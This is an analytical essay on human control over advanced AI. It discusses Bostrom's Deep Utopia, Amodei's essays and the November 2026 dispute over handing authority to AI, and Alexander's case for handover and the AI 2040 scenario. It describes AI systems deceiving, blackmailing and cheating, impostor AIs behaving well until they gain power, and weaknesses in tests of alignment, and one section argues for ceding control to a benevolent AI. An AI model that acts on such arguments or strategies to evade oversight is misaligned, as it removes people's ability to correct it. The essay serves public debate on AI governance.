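Suppose that two sisters in a solved world find draughts dull because nothing depends on who wins. They agree to alter their brains so that whoever loses will be miserable for a month. Each sister now has a strong reason to play well, and a machine cannot play for her, because its win would not count. But the purpose is artificial, however much losing hurts, because they invented the stake to have something to play for. Both could avoid the misery by calling the game off.

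Suppose instead that the sisters have quarrelled for years over their grandmother's violin. An AI could make a perfect copy, but each wants the one their grandmother played, so they agree that the winner will keep it. The stake is again set by agreement, but winning it is a natural purpose because they wanted the violin long before they thought of playing for it. Whether the purpose is natural depends on why the players care about the stake, which the agreement alone does not determine.

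Bostrom also suggests that people could give each other purposes. You might arrange your feelings so that you will be happier if a friend does something, which gives a friend who cares about you a real reason to do it. Alexander turns this into a pledge to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, and finds it "a little gimmicky". The purpose is natural for the friend, because she did not make it up. But if two friends do this for each other, they have together invented both purposes, even though neither invented her own. A society that relied on these exchanges for purpose would be much like the sisters in their first game. It would do better to rely on things people already care about, such as inherited traditions or, in Alexander's example, the World Cup.

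### Is the answer enough?

Favourable reviewers have generally praised Bostrom's questions more than his answers. Kirkus Reviews treats the imagined world as a useful device for examining what gives life meaning. Alexander comes closest to calling Bostrom's answer sufficient, at least for most people. He observes that few of us revolutionise society or pursue a great mission now, and that people who are "just sort of getting by" could go on doing that in utopia, in constant bliss.

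Hammerton is more cautious. He focuses on Bostrom's discussion of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that people whose efforts are entirely redundant would fail this test. He replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has today, and asks why that should not be enough. Bostrom also proposes his own theory, that a meaningful life needs an "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly one that absorbs much of a person's energy and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. Producing good is only one way to have such a purpose.

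This reply denies that meaning requires the power to make a difference, but does not give people back that power. Someone who agrees with Metz will want to know why meaning doesn't require it. Hammerton says that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how to weigh intense pleasure against a loss of meaning, which readers would need to know to decide whether the pleasure makes up for the loss.

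Others wanted a firmer answer. Bostrom's fictional lecturer is about to reveal the meaning of life when a dean cuts him off. Chace was frustrated that the book says so little about the technology's benefits. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) found the book stimulating, "but you don't go home with anything". Hanson complained that its values are those of academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having a great many descendants, which many people in other times wanted most.

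Smith criticizes how Deep Utopia treats power, writing that Bostrom "mostly neglects class relations" and asking who this utopia would be for. Once machines can replace workers, the machines' owners no longer need anybody else, and Smith doubts that Silicon Valley's rich would share their income with the people of Pakistan or Chad. He also fears that people who believe paradise is coming could excuse anything done on the way there. Bostrom can fairly answer that he set these problems aside openly, but doing so also affects what he can say about purpose.

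According to Smith, Bostrom argues that people could not all keep living in luxury unless someone controlled population growth across borders, because a growing population would use up the wealth. Some authority in the solved world must therefore be able to limit how many children people have, as Tegmark's dictator does. Couples might feel differently about obeying that limit if they had helped to set it than if an AI had imposed it.

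Politics is also a possible source of purpose. Alexander notes that Bostrom barely touches on it, though many philosophers have considered it perhaps the highest human activity. Bostrom does mention zones where utopia's machines would not help, so that a climber who fell would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changed her mind after falling and called for rescue, and whether the law should permit such zones at all. People who lacked for nothing could still disagree about these questions. An AI might give them excellent answers, but citizens who wanted to decide for themselves would not have got what they wanted, any more than the couple with the machine-written wedding speech did. Self-government may thus be something nobody can do on a people's behalf. If so, collective control would supply the kind of natural purpose Bostrom is looking for, and he makes his problem harder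 by leaving it out.

### Later work on governance and timing

Bostrom has since written about governance directly in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). The paper describes a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One or more corporations would build AGI within rules that a government sets. They would encourage people around the world to buy shares, and they would strengthen their own corporate governance. They would also have better protection against expropriation, with international agreements where feasible. In a preface, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it for comparison with other proposals, not out of strong conviction.

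The proposal partly answers Smith's question about who would benefit. It also bears on Buterin's complaint that most people outside a leading AI company's home country would have no binding claim to its gains, because foreign shareholders would have one. But people with no savings could not buy shares, while the very rich could buy many. Voting shareholders have a say in how a company runs, which is much less than a say in where civilisation goes. The model also covers only the period in which people develop AGI, so it leaves open who would govern the solved world.

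On his website, Bostrom introduces *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, an older paper he wrote with Carl Shulman, by asking whether AIs might have moral status and political rights. If they did, a democracy in the solved world might include a great many nonhuman voters, and people could lose control of it without anyone breaking the rules.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine. He adopts a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. In the simplest version, let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, *m* the years a person has left without superintelligence, and *M* the years she could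 expect if the launch went well. Launching raises her life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × *M* exceeds *m*. If she has 40 years left and could expect 1,400 after a successful launch, launching raises her life expectancy as long as *p* is below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk that high. His fuller models account for progress in safety, the quality of the extra years, and the possibility that each additional year is worth less than the one before. For many parameter settings, the best strategy in these models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that an overall judgment about the best timing would have to include other factors. Despite these caveats,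 the statistician Olle Haggstrom, who had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a possibly historic alarm bell, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The paper does not address human control either. It weighs how long and how good people's lives would be, but not their say in the decision. The comparison with surgery makes this omission conspicuous, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, while a team building superintelligence would in effect operate on everyone, including people who would have refused.

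### Pets or idle aristocrats

Alexander illustrates the quieter pleasures of a solved world with a stereotypical British aristocrat, who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker and settles by the fire with a Jane Austen novel. The dog spends its day in much the same way, eating well, going for the walk and lying by the fire, and it is about as unnecessary to the running of the world as its owner is. But the aristocrat decides when they go out, and he could also sell the house, dismiss the servants or stand for Parliament.

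Buterin would therefore need to know whether the people in Bostrom's utopia are more like the man or the dog. He would ask whether they could collectively overrule the AI, even if it objected. In Hanson's version, they are aristocrats with extraordinary servants. In Alexander's version, a benevolent superintelligence runs the world, and they are much closer to the dog, although they can redesign themselves. Bostrom's description fits both versions, so Buterin could not tell from it whether to object.

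He hopes that people will keep pace with AI by merging with it, so their power to redesign themselves in a plastic utopia would interest him. They might raise themselves to AI's level, and they would then look much less like pets. They could still be redundant, however, because if a billion minds can do a job equally well, it makes no difference which of them does it. A guide dog is in the opposite position, since it has an owner but makes an enormous difference to that owner's life.

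Bostrom would ask what fills a person's days, whether anyone wants something from her that only she can give, and whether a life can have meaning if any good it produces would have existed anyway. If Metz is right about meaning, the aristocrat may be as badly off as his dog, despite his freedom. If Bostrom is right, even someone living under a Mind in the Culture could have a deeply meaningful life if she loved what was good in it, though Buterin could accept that and still not want her to live there.

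## Human control in Amodei's essays and statements

Amodei hopes democracies will govern in the first years after powerful AI arrives, whereas Bostrom does not say who governs his solved world. But most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about how people would fare. Amodei says much less about how they would stay in charge of machines more capable than themselves, and this contributed to a public dispute in November 2026 about what he wants.

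### Five areas, mostly about wellbeing

The table lists Amodei's main hopes in each of the essay's five areas. The last column is this report's interpretation, because Amodei does not sort his hopes by who decides.

| Area | What he hopes for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections, 95 per cent less cancer, lifespans of about 150 years | Each person |
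| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and better everyday experience for everyone | Each person, perhaps with an "AI coach" |
| Poverty | In a "dream scenario", growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries | Governments, perhaps with AI "finance ministers" |
| Peace and governance | Democracies lead the world, with fairer courts and better public services | Elected governments |
| Work and meaning | People live for relationships and difficult projects | Left open |

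The first three areas are almost entirely about wellbeing, and Tegmark's benevolent dictator could provide nearly all of it without elections. Beyond curing mental illness, Amodei thinks people could spend much more of their lives in states of inspiration, compassion or "meditative peace". A believer in the pleasure theory might value this more than anything else in the essay.

In these areas, Amodei treats freedom as personal choice. He hopes for a "biological freedom" in which people control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and everyone is "empowered to choose what they want to become". He worries that the people least able to make good decisions might refuse technologies that would help them decide better, and so become an underclass. He does not think it ethical to force them, though a caretaker that cared only about wellbeing would be willing to. He would rather improve people's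 understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. That is harmless if the AI explains things honestly, but an AI that could persuade anyone of anything could override people's choices without force.

On poverty, Amodei comes close to giving AI a share in government. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments should not turn their economic policy over to one even if it could. But he also suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or exceed the growth of about 10 per cent a year that several East Asian countries achieved in the late twentieth century. These views are compatible, because the East Asian planners used a few policies, such as promoting exports, rather than running the whole economy, and an AI might do the same. He also asks how poor countries could adopt such systems while keeping their self-determination.

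Still, an AI acting as finance minister would be governing. A country keeps collective control if its cabinet can overrule and dismiss the AI, just as the town could dismiss the AI in charge of its river. But growth of 20 per cent a year would make an economy about six times as large in ten years, and a cabinet would find it hard to dismiss the adviser it credited with that growth.

### A coalition of democracies

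Amodei expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he sees no similar reason for it to advance democracy. He fears it will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and says people will have to fight for it.

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly and delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He hopes that as more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain. He also suggests that uncensored AI might help dissidents within autocracies. He imagines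 everyone carrying a superhumanly effective AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold over a population.

All of this concerns which people will control AI. Amodei is describing a world where everything goes right, so the AI itself works as intended and the threat to collective control comes from other people. If the democracies won and their elected governments really directed the AI, their citizens would have collective control. People elsewhere would have no vote in the coalition, and their share of the benefits would depend on its good will, much as the subjects of Pettit's potentate depend on his. Amodei could fairly answer that many of them have no vote now and that the coalition aims to get them one. Buterin's objection to racing ahead because "we are the good guys" still applies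 to the plan.

Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to improve themselves. He thinks it could help courts decide similar cases consistently, watch for rights violations, find common ground among citizens, and help people get the benefits they are legally entitled to. He pictures AI working alongside judges and is "not suggesting that we literally replace" them. He also thinks researchers could inspect AI for hidden bias in a way that nobody can inspect a judge.

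### Outdone, or unnecessary?

Amodei finds work and meaning harder to discuss than the other areas because societies tend to settle these questions slowly and without a plan. He imagines an objector who accepts that the world has become rich, fair and democratic, but asks how people will find meaning and support themselves when AIs do everything.

Amodei argues that a task need not become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He says that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and that most people don't seem to mind. He spends plenty of time swimming, walking, playing video games and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value. If he spends a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, he doesn't much care that someone somewhere is far better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that people who want to achieve something could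 still spend years on a very difficult project.

The argument works for the cyclist, who wants to ride up the mountain himself, but less well for a nurse of average ability. She is also far from the best in the world, but her patients need her because the best nurses are busy with others. An AI that could care for every patient would make her unnecessary, which is worse than being outdone. Amodei partly acknowledges this when he says that people today, unlike those in the future he describes, can still contribute economically. He compares the difficult projects of that future to research, acting in Hollywood and founding companies. But a researcher who could quickly get her answer from an AI would be doing something closer to a crossword, and Bostrom would call her purpose artificial, though she might enjoy the work very much.

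His answer to the second question begins with comparative advantage, the economic principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse at everything. While AI does 90 per cent of a job, people do the other 10 per cent and become much more productive. Even if AI did everything better, people might still have some work as long as computing was scarce. Suppose an hour of computing produces either 100 pages of translation or ten building inspections, while an hour of a person's time produces one page or half an inspection. The AI gives up ten pages of translation for each inspection, while the person gives up only two, so people should inspect buildings and let the AI translate.

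The same figures show why this might not last. The person's half-inspection takes an hour and saves three minutes of computing. If computing costs $200 an hour, an employer could pay up to $10 for that work. If the price of computing falls to $2 an hour, the same work is worth ten cents. People would still have a comparative advantage, but it would not earn them enough to live on. Amodei expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that the present economy stops making sense, and he considers this a harder problem than finding meaning.

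### What AIs might choose to reward

Amodei offers several guesses about what could come next. One is a large basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the solution. Another is a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people huge resources based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment he says would be "ultimately derived from human values". He also mentions Whuffie, a reputation-based currency from a Cory Doctorow novel, and the possibility that people stay economically valuable after all. He says that all these solutions have "tons of possible problems" and that some directions would be exploitative or dystopian.

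An economy in which AIs decide what to reward people for is an odd idea to find in a hopeful essay, even as one guess among several. Suppose the AIs pay a man to keep bees because they think beekeeping deserves encouragement. Nobody votes on what employers and customers reward today either, but employers need workers, and most customers are workers themselves, so each side has something the other wants. The AIs would not need the beekeeper's honey, so if they decided to reward choir singing instead, he could not bargain or strike. Their judgment would derive from human values, but that would protect him only if people could still correct it.

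In early November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, presents this as a rebuke to thinking at Anthropic. Altman's wish conflicts with a future in which people do only what AI chooses to reward. People in that future might have money, leisure and much private choice, but the AIs would decide which kinds of human life to encourage.

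### The Culture as a hopeful model

Amodei borrowed his essay's title from Richard Brautigan's poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. Near the end of the essay, he says the principles of Banks's Culture are "not unlike" his own. Buterin had used the Culture as an example of what he did not want. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, a man from the Culture visits a cruel, militaristic empire that chooses its leaders through a very complex game. A player's strategy tends to reflect his outlook on life, and the visitor beats the emperor.

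Amodei takes the story to mean that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed by the ruthless. He thinks such values build up from many small moral decisions that are hard to argue with. For example, if nobody should let their own child die of a preventable disease, then everyone's children deserve the same protection, and people ought to work together to prevent the disease. He believes steps like these lead from simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy towards the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

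Buterin read the same novels but focused on who gives the orders. *The Player of Games* supports his reading, because its hero learns only at the end that Contact sent him to bring the empire down. Both men could be right, since a society can have humane values and still leave its citizens with little control. But in Amodei's account small decisions lead to democracy, while in the Culture Minds run nearly everything, and he does not mention them. He may have been thinking only of the Culture's values, or he may not have seen its rulers as a problem.

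The blogger Jack Despain Zhou (2026) takes a dark view of the essay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describing a future where AI does everything essential and people enjoy the benefits of replacement by "loving, paternalistic intelligences". The claim about AI's role fairly describes what Amodei expects in the long run. "Paternalistic" is harder to defend, because it normally means overruling people for their own good, and Amodei would not do that even to people who refuse technologies that would help them.

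### From hope to caution

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the risks he had earlier set aside. He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when a country of 50 million people suddenly appears. Its inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as everyone else. The adviser should worry that they might try to dominate the world, or that terrorists or a would-be dictator could use them. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or change society too quickly for it to stay stable.

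Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He disagrees with people who believe AI could never make that choice because its makers train it to obey, pointing out that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also finds it too simple to say that training will inevitably make AI seek power, since models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. But he thinks they could still go wrong in strange ways, for example by concluding that they are in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players.

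He is also wary of people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he supports laws to protect civil liberties from AI abuse within democracies, and that he calls for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", including the "good" actors who keep bad ones in check. This partly addresses the worry about his coalition, which would otherwise depend heavily on its members' good sense.

In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its AI model, describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining the ways people oversee and correct AI. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to help them think for themselves. The company expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. However, it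 considers giving them irrevocable high-stakes power a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. This is mostly a case for human control as insurance while nobody can verify an AI's values, and it leaves open what Anthropic would want if somebody could verify them.

By September, Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast for precautions to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) summarises Amodei's three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access to the leading laboratories, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours, but President Trump rejected it as a gift to China.

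Slower progress makes human control more useful as insurance, because people have a better chance of noticing and correcting a failure. It does not determine which people get to make those corrections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's risks depend on the choices of those who build it "and the societies that govern it", and proposed principles for legislation. The principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.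 Such laws would partly satisfy Karpf, since they would bind Anthropic too. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

### The dispute of 25 November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported on Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her unnamed sources said these employees reasoned that once AI can protect people better than any human can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. She also cited a slide from several years earlier, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

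Her evidence about Amodei came from his public remarks. He told the New York Times in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans made worse decisions. These remarks show that he is willing to let AI drive, run experiments and perhaps fight, but not that he wants it to decide humanity's direction.

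Amodei answered on X later that day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. Castro reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

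If Amodei meant his statement about security literally, he would keep human control even if an AI were certain to keep people safer. Someone who wanted control only as insurance would give it up in that case, so his refusal would mean that he values self-government for its own sake. That position is close to Buterin's and goes further than Claude's constitution. It also fits a little awkwardly with Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons, which would replace human decisions for the sake of security.

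He could reconcile the two with the main distinction in his answer, between handing government to AI and automating particular tasks. He opposes handing government to AI. He has mixed views about automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, but often favours it because it could save many lives. He thought that companies might have to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and that AI should not develop more powerful AI without limits. A Chinese news report on his post, 凤凰网科技's *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026), adds that people might want to do some things themselves, even where AI does them better, so that they still understand and control important matters. He also said that no single actor should decide such questions.

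Amodei then accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeated slogans about human control but sold products that automated just as much as Anthropic's. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that same month, so his statements and Amodei's were similar. But if Amodei is right about the products, Anthropic's do no more than its rivals' to keep people in control. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest, and Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading the week before, fell below their initial price that day.

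Amodei's denial only partly addressed the report. The headline was about free will, but Mills had attributed a milder view to people at Anthropic, that humanity should give up "some decision-making power". Amodei rejected the stronger claim and spoke for himself, so his denial did not show what his employees believed. Axios told Castro's magazine, Newsweek, that it stood by the report.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) finds Amodei's appeal to democracy hollow. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with a project to replace people with machines, because "No one voted for this" and nobody would if given the chance. This objection would stand even if no AI ever ruled anyone. Collective control includes the power to decide not to build something, and rules about *how* to build it do not give people that power. Amodei could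 reply that nobody voted for cars or computers either, and that legislatures can still intervene. But by his own account AI will change far more than cars did, so the case for asking people first is stronger.

On 4 December, Mowshowitz called the Axios report's framing uncharitable at best. He wrote that people will of course let AIs make some decisions, and that his own coding assistant was doing so at that moment. He said the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knew. The closest thing he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubted the slide had received full corporate approval. Williams disagreed the next day, saying it was reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders.

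Amodei's admiration for the Culture in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and the economy of AI rewards he describes there, give some support to Williams's inference. But the same essay, written two years before the quarrel, also contains the passages on democracy and self-determination, and Amodei puts much more weight on those. His colleagues' statements are better evidence about Anthropic than about him. Williams may still be right to worry, because someone can sincerely oppose handover while leading a company whose work makes it more likely.

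### When automated tasks add up

Governing means setting goals and rules for other people and having the final say over them. An AI that only automates a task pursues a goal someone else has set, as when a self-driving car takes a passenger to the destination they chose.

Other tasks are harder to classify. A city that uses AI to assess disability benefit claims may have written the rules itself, but no set of rules covers every case. After the AI has decided 10,000 claims that the rules don't settle, its pattern of decisions has become the city's policy, roughly as judges' rulings built up the common law. Officials can still correct that policy if they notice what it is.

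A larger difficulty arises when a town automates many tasks, none of which amounts to governing. Suppose the town with the river automates its floodgates one year and its electricity prices the next, then lets AI forecast the budget, answer residents' letters and summarise evidence for the council. The councillors still vote on everything. Twenty years later, nobody in the town can work the floodgates by hand, and AI drafts the options the councillors choose between and summarises the reasons for choosing them. Nobody proposed handing over the town, but it can no longer reverse these decisions without risking a flood.

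Automating many tasks may be unsafe even if automating each one is safe. If the town has automated 100 tasks and has an independent 99 per cent chance of being able to take back each one, it has only a 37 per cent chance of being able to take back all of them. Real tasks are not independent, since one good emergency plan might cover many of them and one lost skill might affect many. But an official who checked each task separately would miss the combined risk.

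The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar more than he fears killer robots. He imagines that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People in that position could still vote, but they would struggle to use their votes to change anything in particular.

Amodei's own exception shows that his distinction is not enough. Writing software from start to finish is one of his examples of a task, yet he wants limits on it when the software is a more powerful AI. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), Anthropic maintains that it would be unsafe for Claude to build the next frontier model on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding. The same article reports that, by Anthropic's own June figures, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent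 of the code the company was merging into its codebase. Each piece of that code was a task, and Anthropic could keep automating such tasks until Claude was in effect directing the company's research, without anyone having decided that it should.

His suggestion that people keep doing some things themselves is a better test, because it applies to what they can still do after all the automation so far. They would have to understand the machines' work well enough to object to it, and be able to take the work back. To keep its surgeons in practice, a hospital would have to let them operate on patients whom a machine would treat more safely. A company that kept people in its research might fall behind one that did not. Amodei accepts that people should sometimes stay in charge even though they make worse decisions than machines. He would still have to say in which cases, and how to get his competitors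 to do the same.

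## The argument for handing control to a benevolent AI

Anyone who thinks people should stay in charge even where machines would decide better has to explain what people gain by it. Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) argues that they may gain nothing. Alexander treats the state as a provider of services such as order and coordination. In his view, if machines provided those services better, people would lose nothing that a liberal should value by handing over control.

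Part of this argument's appeal is that most people take very little part in governing. People are no less free because they have never met the engineers who run their city's sewers, and they probably know even less about the officials who set interest rates. Liberals have generally wanted a state that protects people while they raise families, worship and trade as they please. If the state exists only to protect people, most of what makes their lives worth living lies outside it and could survive if an AI took over that job.

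People who fear being at the mercy of a powerful AI are already at the mercy of powerful humans. A handful of leaders could start a nuclear war tomorrow, and hardly anyone can vote for or against more than one of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes broken treaties, secret cheating and nuclear war as problems of "misaligned humans doing bad things". If a benevolent AI took charge of the weapons, people would depend on it, but much less on one another's restraint.

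### From guardian to god

Alexander distinguishes several versions of handover and calls the fifth "God". Teslo thinks this is the one Alexander favours. It applies only if people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. In that case, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests simply prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

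Parekh (2026), in *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, illustrates the range with a slider that starts at present-day human control and passes through "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" before it reaches "God". The first name alludes to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army later saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and more than once removed an elected government. A night-watchman state is one that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. Nozick defended such a state in the same book as the experience machine. Taken at face value, the names suggest these arrangements:

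| Version | What the AI does | What people still decide | Nearest of Tegmark's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Stays out of daily politics but steps in to protect the constitution | Everything except whether to overturn the constitution | Gatekeeper, with more to guard |
| President Claude | Holds the highest executive office | Laws, and perhaps who holds the office | Benevolent dictator, or none if voters can remove it |
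| Parliament of Angels | Many AIs debate and make the laws | Their private lives, and whatever the AIs refer to them | Benevolent dictator, with many heads |
| Night Watchman | Keeps the peace and enforces contracts | How to live and what to build together | Gatekeeper or libertarian utopia |
| God | Arranges the world as it sees fit | Whatever the AI leaves to them | Whichever the AI chooses |

The Night Watchman's place next to God makes more sense if the order reflects how hard the AI would be to remove, not how many decisions it would make. Voters might refuse a president a second term. A watchman makes far fewer decisions than a president, but one strong enough to stop every army could also stop anyone who tried to dismiss it.

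"God" leaves the AI to choose among Tegmark's scenarios. It might decide to be a benevolent dictator or a protector god. Alexander's phrase "for itself and for humanity" even allows for the "descendants" scenario. A fully aligned AI would presumably not do anything that people hated, but that may not rule out "descendants", because Tegmark's last humans die out contentedly.

### How *AI 2040* pictures handover

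Teslo struggled to find a concrete description of handover. The best she found was in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its listed authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Alexander wrote some of the text, though he is unlisted. The non-profit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It offers the new scenario, also called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

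In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while other governments behave as they plausibly would. The United States and China agree to move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. They raise the permitted capability of AI at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A "citizens' dividend" from the AI economy more than covers everyone's material needs. People do not yet trust the AIs, so they keep them in guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Billions of the AIs work on alignment.

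In Alexander's scenario, people are very certain by around 2040 that the AIs are fully aligned, and they hand them what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI that controls them refuses. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says that if they said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. The superintelligences then help to plan humanity's future among the stars, in consultation with human governments.

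People in this world could still vote on taxes, schools and dams. But in an emergency, the AI controlling the missiles would decide which orders were policy and which were part of a coup. An order to fire on an invading fleet might be madness or legitimate defence, depending on facts that reasonable people would dispute. Humanity would keep collective control only while the AI allowed it, much like the town that votes on its river while an AI could override the vote.

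*AI 2040* therefore passes through two of Tegmark's scenarios. In the 2030s, people confine the AIs and use what they invent, as in his enslaved god scenario, although these AIs are less capable. After the handover, the AIs resemble his gatekeeper, except that they also guard against coups and nuclear war.

### Four premises

The full case for handover, as Alexander's "God" version needs it, depends on four premises:

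1. The AI is benevolent, and it would govern better than people do.
2. People can know this before they hand over power.
3. Government is valuable only for what it provides.
4. The alternatives to handover are worse.

Milder versions require trusting the AI on fewer matters. People would have to trust a Night Watchman's judgment about violence and property, for example, but not about how to educate children.

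People disagree about what benevolence requires, which is a problem for the first premise. A benevolent AI that accepted the pleasure theory of wellbeing might put everyone into experience machines, and another benevolent AI that accepted a list theory would regard this as a catastrophe. Alexander acknowledges the difficulty in his account of *AI 2040*. Before the handover, people debate how far AIs should follow government orders, the general will of humanity, or their own search for moral truth. He expects this debate to end with countries, companies or individuals giving their own values to their own AIs, which would then bargain to settle conflicts.

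Such an outcome would be quite different from rule by a single benevolent AI. An AI loyal to a government that persecutes a minority would bargain for what that government wants, and the minority might have no AI of its own. A handoverist could answer that people have never agreed about what is good and that human governments bargain with much worse information. That is a fair reason to think bargaining AIs would improve on present diplomacy, but a weaker reason to think people could safely leave everything to them.

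### Knowing that it is benevolent

Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. An AI that wanted power would have every reason to behave well until it got it. Suppose people are 90 per cent confident that an AI is benevolent rather than an impostor. They devise a test that a benevolent AI always passes and an impostor passes 80 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, their confidence should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 92 per cent. Repeating the test would not help much if an impostor able to pass once could pass every time. To reach 99.9 per cent, they would need a test that caught 99 impostors in 100, and they would still face one chance in a thousand of a permanent tyrant.

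*AI 2040* gives people about a decade to find better tests. Researchers read the AIs' written reasoning. Once the race has stopped, nobody has an incentive to make that reasoning unreadable. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs under extreme security to see how they behave. In the best case, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that they can prove is aligned, or at least "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction.

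A proof would be far stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it could only show that the AI meets a formal description of benevolence. People would still have to judge whether they had described the right thing. They would also be vetting a different AI from the one that eventually had the most power, because in the scenario they examine machines of roughly human genius and then rely on those machines to make superintelligence safe. A slight error in that first judgement could carry into everything that followed, when people would be much less able to detect it.

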